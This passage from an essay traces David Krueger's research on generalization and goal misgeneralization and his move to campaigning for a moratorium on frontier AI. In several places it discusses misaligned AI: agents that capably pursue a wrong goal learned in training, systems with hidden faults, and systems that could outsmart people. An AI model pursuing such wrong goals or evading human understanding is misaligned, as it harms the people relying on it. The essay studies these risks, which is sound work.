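Krueger also proposed the formal definition, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old position were almost certainly goal-directed by this test, while paths that wandered at random had only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

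The colour classifier and the CoinRun agent both learned a cue that worked in training but later stopped matching the intended one. Colour was less reliable in one of the classifier's training domains than in the other, and REx depends on such differences. But in CoinRun, running right earned the reward in every training level, so dividing the levels into domains would have produced equal risks. REx could have helped only if running right had failed in some of those levels.

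The consequences can differ too. A classifier that relies on colour gives wrong labels, while an agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to pursue it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that some improvements in generalization could make matters worse. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

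The 2022 paper has only a slight link to REx. Langosco and colleagues cite REx and IRM together and suggest that learning invariant predictors "might help" an agent identify the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed the project before Krueger joined, and nothing in the paper suggests that it grew out of REx.

### Training against regret

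*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a possible remedy for goal misgeneralization when levels that reveal a wrong goal are rare in training. Its seven authors include Krueger but not Courville.

Suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels, and an agent's score in each level runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may leave it with the wrong goal. The team's alternative uses regret, which is the best achievable score in a level minus the agent's score. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary would choose only levels where the cheese has moved, and the agent's average loss could rise from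 0.01 to as much as 1.

The team proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, which practical methods do only approximately.

They tested the idea in three mazes, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the mazes, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally worked with lower shares. The most advanced one was robust at every share tested when it had the best achievable score for each level. When it used an estimate of that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance.

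Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite neither REx nor IRM, so any connection between their regret method and REx is an inference from the shared problem. Both methods stop a good average from hiding a failure in rare or unusual conditions. Regret has the advantage, in principle, that an unsolvable level produces none, because the best achievable score there is also zero, whereas REx can't distinguish an inherently noisy domain from one the model has learned badly. Krueger's team had tried subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk to allow for noise, without success. But the regret method needs access to levels that reveal the failure and a reliable reward in them, while REx was meant for domains unavailable during training.

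## Why Krueger studied generalization, and his turn to advocacy

Krueger has consistently said that he was worried about AI before he studied it. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk from AI, he says he entered the field because he feared advanced AI's effects on society, particularly extinction. The profile is undated but comes from his time at Cambridge, so he wrote it at least eight years after he reached Montreal.

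Safety was nevertheless not his main reason for choosing the four thesis projects, though Krueger thinks in retrospect that all four probably help somewhat with alignment. He doesn't say what his main reason was, but he lists general reasons why someone worried about extinction might do technical research, including building a reputation that makes later advocacy more effective.

### A worry older than the research

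The fullest account is Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir he published online in parts. He thought of AI as science fiction until he started at Reed College in 2007, when an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. He took every related course he could find and concluded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that it was at least a century away.

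Krueger's fears at the time were largely about society. Competition was already producing things nobody wanted, such as climate change and the threat of nuclear war, and he thought it might also drive people to replace themselves with machines. Hinton's lectures in late 2012 made this seem urgent, because Krueger now expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) likewise wrote that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime.

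These recollections all come from someone who now campaigns on the subject, so an email that Krueger reproduces in the memoir is better evidence. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on AI, along with a document on research priorities. Bengio, then one of Krueger's master's supervisors, sent an article criticizing the letter to the laboratory's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed "more with the alarmists" and that the priorities document lacked urgency. He called political change an even bigger priority than research, because companies and countries would profit from more powerful AI immediately, whatever the long-term risks. The discussion drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

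The text of the email comes from Krueger, but he sent it to a whole laboratory, whose members could contradict a false version. The email predates Zoneout and all four thesis articles, so his worry can't have started with his research on generalization.

Krueger does not seem to have picked up the worry from his colleagues either. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. He remembers Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. In the second part of the memoir, Krueger says Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably study the problem. By about 2016, around the start of his doctorate, Krueger was telling strangers at conferences that he worked on AI safety. He does not mention Courville in either part of the memoir.

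### From generalization to alignment

In the thesis, Krueger explains why research on generalization should matter for alignment. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Users need AI systems to generalize as they intend, because instructions and training data can't cover every situation.
2. Tests on familiar data show how often a system is right, but not how it arrives at its answers.
3. Behaviour under distribution shift reveals more about how a system generalizes.
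4. Research on generalization, especially under distribution shift, therefore helps with alignment.

Krueger illustrates the need for shared concepts with a hypothetical system that is told "Make me a sandwich" and turns the user into one. A user can't rule out every such misreading in advance and has to rely on the system to interpret the request roughly as a person would.

His evidence that ordinary tests don't establish this comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Even networks that match human scores on a standard test make these mistakes. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the alterations exploit real patterns in the data that predict the label but that people don't use. A network can therefore score highly using concepts unlike ours. Ordinary tests can also miss mistakes that are very rare but very serious.

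Testing under distribution shift reveals more because it separates cues that coincide in training, as with the cow on the beach. But a test in one new setting exposes only the wrong rules that fail there, so a classifier that recognizes cows on the beach may still miss them in snow. Krueger acknowledges that nobody can guarantee good performance on new data without making assumptions about those data.

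He also raises a deeper problem, that generalizing well is different from generalizing like a human. Current networks often fail to match human concepts. He cites Schott and colleagues, who tested many methods on images that varied in basic properties. None of the methods reliably predicted those properties outside the training distribution, even when the training data included the correct values.

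A more capable system might have better concepts than ours. It could tell its users that an answer is correct for reasons they can't understand. So when a system's answer about an unfamiliar case differs from a person's, that alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Which one is wrong is obvious when the question is about a cow, but it may not be in the cases that matter most for safety. Krueger regards a system with better concepts as more dangerous than one with poor concepts, because it could outsmart people.

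An advance in alignment might not make extinction less likely. Krueger describes three stages that AI systems would pass through if alignment improved smoothly. In the first, they are too poorly aligned to seem useful. In the second, they seem useful but have serious faults that nobody has detected. In the third, their benefits are worth the remaining risk. Moving from the first stage to the second could increase the danger, because people would start to rely on the systems.

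Competition is another obstacle. Krueger compares suddenly having a perfect method for aligning each AI system with its user to everyone waking up a million times smarter. Ambitious people might quickly find ways around the institutions that now restrain them, which could lead to a seizure of power or unrestrained conflict.

The argument gives a good reason to think generalization research is relevant to alignment, but a weaker reason to choose it over other safety work. Krueger wrote the argument after the papers and presents it as a retrospective view, so it can't show why he did the research.

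### Agents that pay to see their rewards

Two of the thesis articles, though, grew out of earlier work on a safety problem. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied agents that must accept a penalty to find out how well they are doing. They had first presented the paper, which Courville did not coauthor, at a 2016 workshop. Krueger's coauthors Owain Evans, who had supervised his internship, and Jan Leike were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked there on existential risk.

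The agent earns a reward after every action but sees it only if it pays a fee, which stands for the human labour of judging what the agent did. In the simplest version, it chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Over n rounds, it tries to minimize

Regretₙ = E[Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ)]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and c is the fee. Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't.

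One test had six options with average rewards between 0.4 and 0.7, 10,000 rounds, and a penalty of 2 each time the agent looked at its reward. Looking every round would add up to 20,000 in penalties. An agent that never looked and always chose one of the worst options would lose only about 3,000 compared with always choosing the best. The best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a look learns nothing from that round and has less time left to use what it might learn later.

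A single observation rarely changes which option seems best, so an agent that values each observation separately stops observing too early. The team's rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent continues only if their total cost is less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the option it currently rates best. The rule never quite beat the other methods, but it performed more consistently across different observation costs.

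When an agent's actions lead from one situation to another, some rewards aren't worth learning. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve a player's choices. To work out the value of observing a reward, the agent compares how well it would do with and without the information, averaged over the environments it considers possible. Krueger then tried to make that averaging possible for neural networks.

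Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, with Courville as last author, trained a network, h, to turn random noise ε into the parameters θ = h(ε) of a second network, so that disagreement among the resulting networks indicates uncertainty. The training maximizes

E[log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ)]

where D is the training data, p(θ) expresses prior assumptions about the parameters, and q(θ) is the probability density that h gives to θ. The first term favours parameters that fit the data, and the second favours plausible ones. The third favours variety, without which h would ignore the noise and always produce the same network. To calculate q(θ), the team made h invertible, so that they could trace any parameters back to the noise that produced them. For large networks, h generates only a scaling factor for each unit, which keeps the cost manageable.

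In a small demonstration, the second network computed a × b × x, and the right answer was approximately x. Setting a and b both to 1 works, as does setting both to −1. The method found both solutions, while a simpler approximation would generally find only one.

The practical results were mixed. In one experiment, a network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose 10 more for labelling. Bayesian hypernetworks began badly but beat the other methods after enough rounds, if they kept their learned parameters between rounds. They did less well at detecting unfamiliar images. The team tested how well networks trained on digits could distinguish digits from letters, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The hypernetwork scored 90.1 and an ordinary network 81.1, but a simpler method based on dropout scored 97.8.

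The paper explicitly gives safety as a motive. It notes that unexpected mistakes can be dangerous, and that a system that can anticipate them could ask a person for help or shut itself down. Courville thus put his name to a safety argument in 2017, though the paper is about harmful mistakes in general and doesn't mention extinction.

The generators in that paper had trouble with separate peaks because they transformed each random number x into μ + σx, where μ and σ could depend on the numbers before it. This can move or stretch a peak but can't split it. *Neural Autoregressive Flows* (Huang, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) replaced this linear function with a curve computed by a small neural network. Positive weights and strictly increasing activation functions keep the curve rising, so it stays invertible, and its bends can split one peak into several.

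In their introduction, Huang and colleagues presented the method as an advance in modelling data and estimating uncertainty. They didn't mention safety there, and the paper gives little sign that the research began with concern about the cost of human supervision.

In his thesis, Krueger is more hopeful about using uncertainty to decide when to ask for help than to catch every error. A poorly chosen question wastes some effort, but a single missed error could in principle lead to extinction. He notes that even choosing questions better than at random is hard.

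### From the thesis to a moratorium

Krueger was already discussing a ban on AI research in his 2021 thesis. Besides technical work, he considered global coordination, in which humanity might agree on a maximum extinction risk from AI, such as 1% per century. If technical work made no progress, he wrote, countries might prohibit AI research and development entirely until suitable safety procedures existed. He called this the most extreme case and acknowledged that it could delay great benefits, including cures for diseases. He also thought that narrow technical work on alignment might reduce the risk significantly.

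He soon sounded less hopeful about technical work. In the Future of Life Institute profile, he called it unlikely to be decisive. In January 2023, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023) quoted him as saying that he didn't think alignment was "a problem that can be solved". He expected improvement, but not enough to make the most advanced systems safe, so he thought people would have to agree not to build or deploy some of them.

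In his lecture slides from that year, *AI Safety and AI Alignment*, Krueger calls distribution shift a "key problem" for making systems reliable and lists goal misgeneralization among the ways they fail. But he also gives an example that better generalization would not fix. A government in a conflict must choose between a well-tested AI system that keeps a person in control and gives it a 10% chance of winning, and a faster, less predictable one that gives it a 90% chance. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk given that December, Krueger (2023) added that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so developers have too little incentive to pay for it.

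By then Krueger had initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, responded in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Years earlier, Ng had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the second part of his memoir, Krueger replies that we shouldn't wait just because the risk seems far off, since dealing with it could require major scientific breakthroughs or a coordinated international response.

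Krueger now runs Evitable and is on leave from his university post for 2026. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), he argues that other efforts to make society resilient are pointless if humanity dies out. In *David Krueger on AI*, a radio interview on Morning Answer Chicago, he condemned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

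Krueger's testimony to the Canadian parliamentary committee suggests one way his research may have shaped his politics. He told the committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That resembles his argument in the thesis about the limits of tests on familiar data. In the thesis he treated those limits as a reason to study generalization, but in Parliament he treated the lack of adequate tests as a reason to stop building more powerful systems. He doesn't say that his research caused this shift, and he had already put political change ahead of research in the 2015 email.

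In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, reported that Krueger welcomed the call but thought the proposals too weak and too slow. He demanded an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". The ban he had described in 2021 would have lasted until safety procedures existed. The two bans may differ little in practice, because he told the Canadian committee that he didn't expect any amount of investment to solve the problems of control and testing in the foreseeable future.

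A serious objection to a moratorium is that it would only hand the lead to whoever ignored it, and American opponents usually name China. Krueger replied in his testimony that the race is not inevitable, because very few suppliers can make the most advanced AI chips. He said governments could eliminate those chips and the factories that produce them. He allowed that there may be ways to stop the race that require less sacrifice, but considered stopping it worth even this one.

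His reply addresses enforcement better than politics. Because the supply chain is concentrated, fewer governments and companies would have to cooperate, but they may also have the most to lose by cooperating. A country that expected its rivals to cheat would also have reason to keep its chips. Krueger had written in the thesis that controlling such competition seemed "incredibly difficult" in the current geopolitical order.
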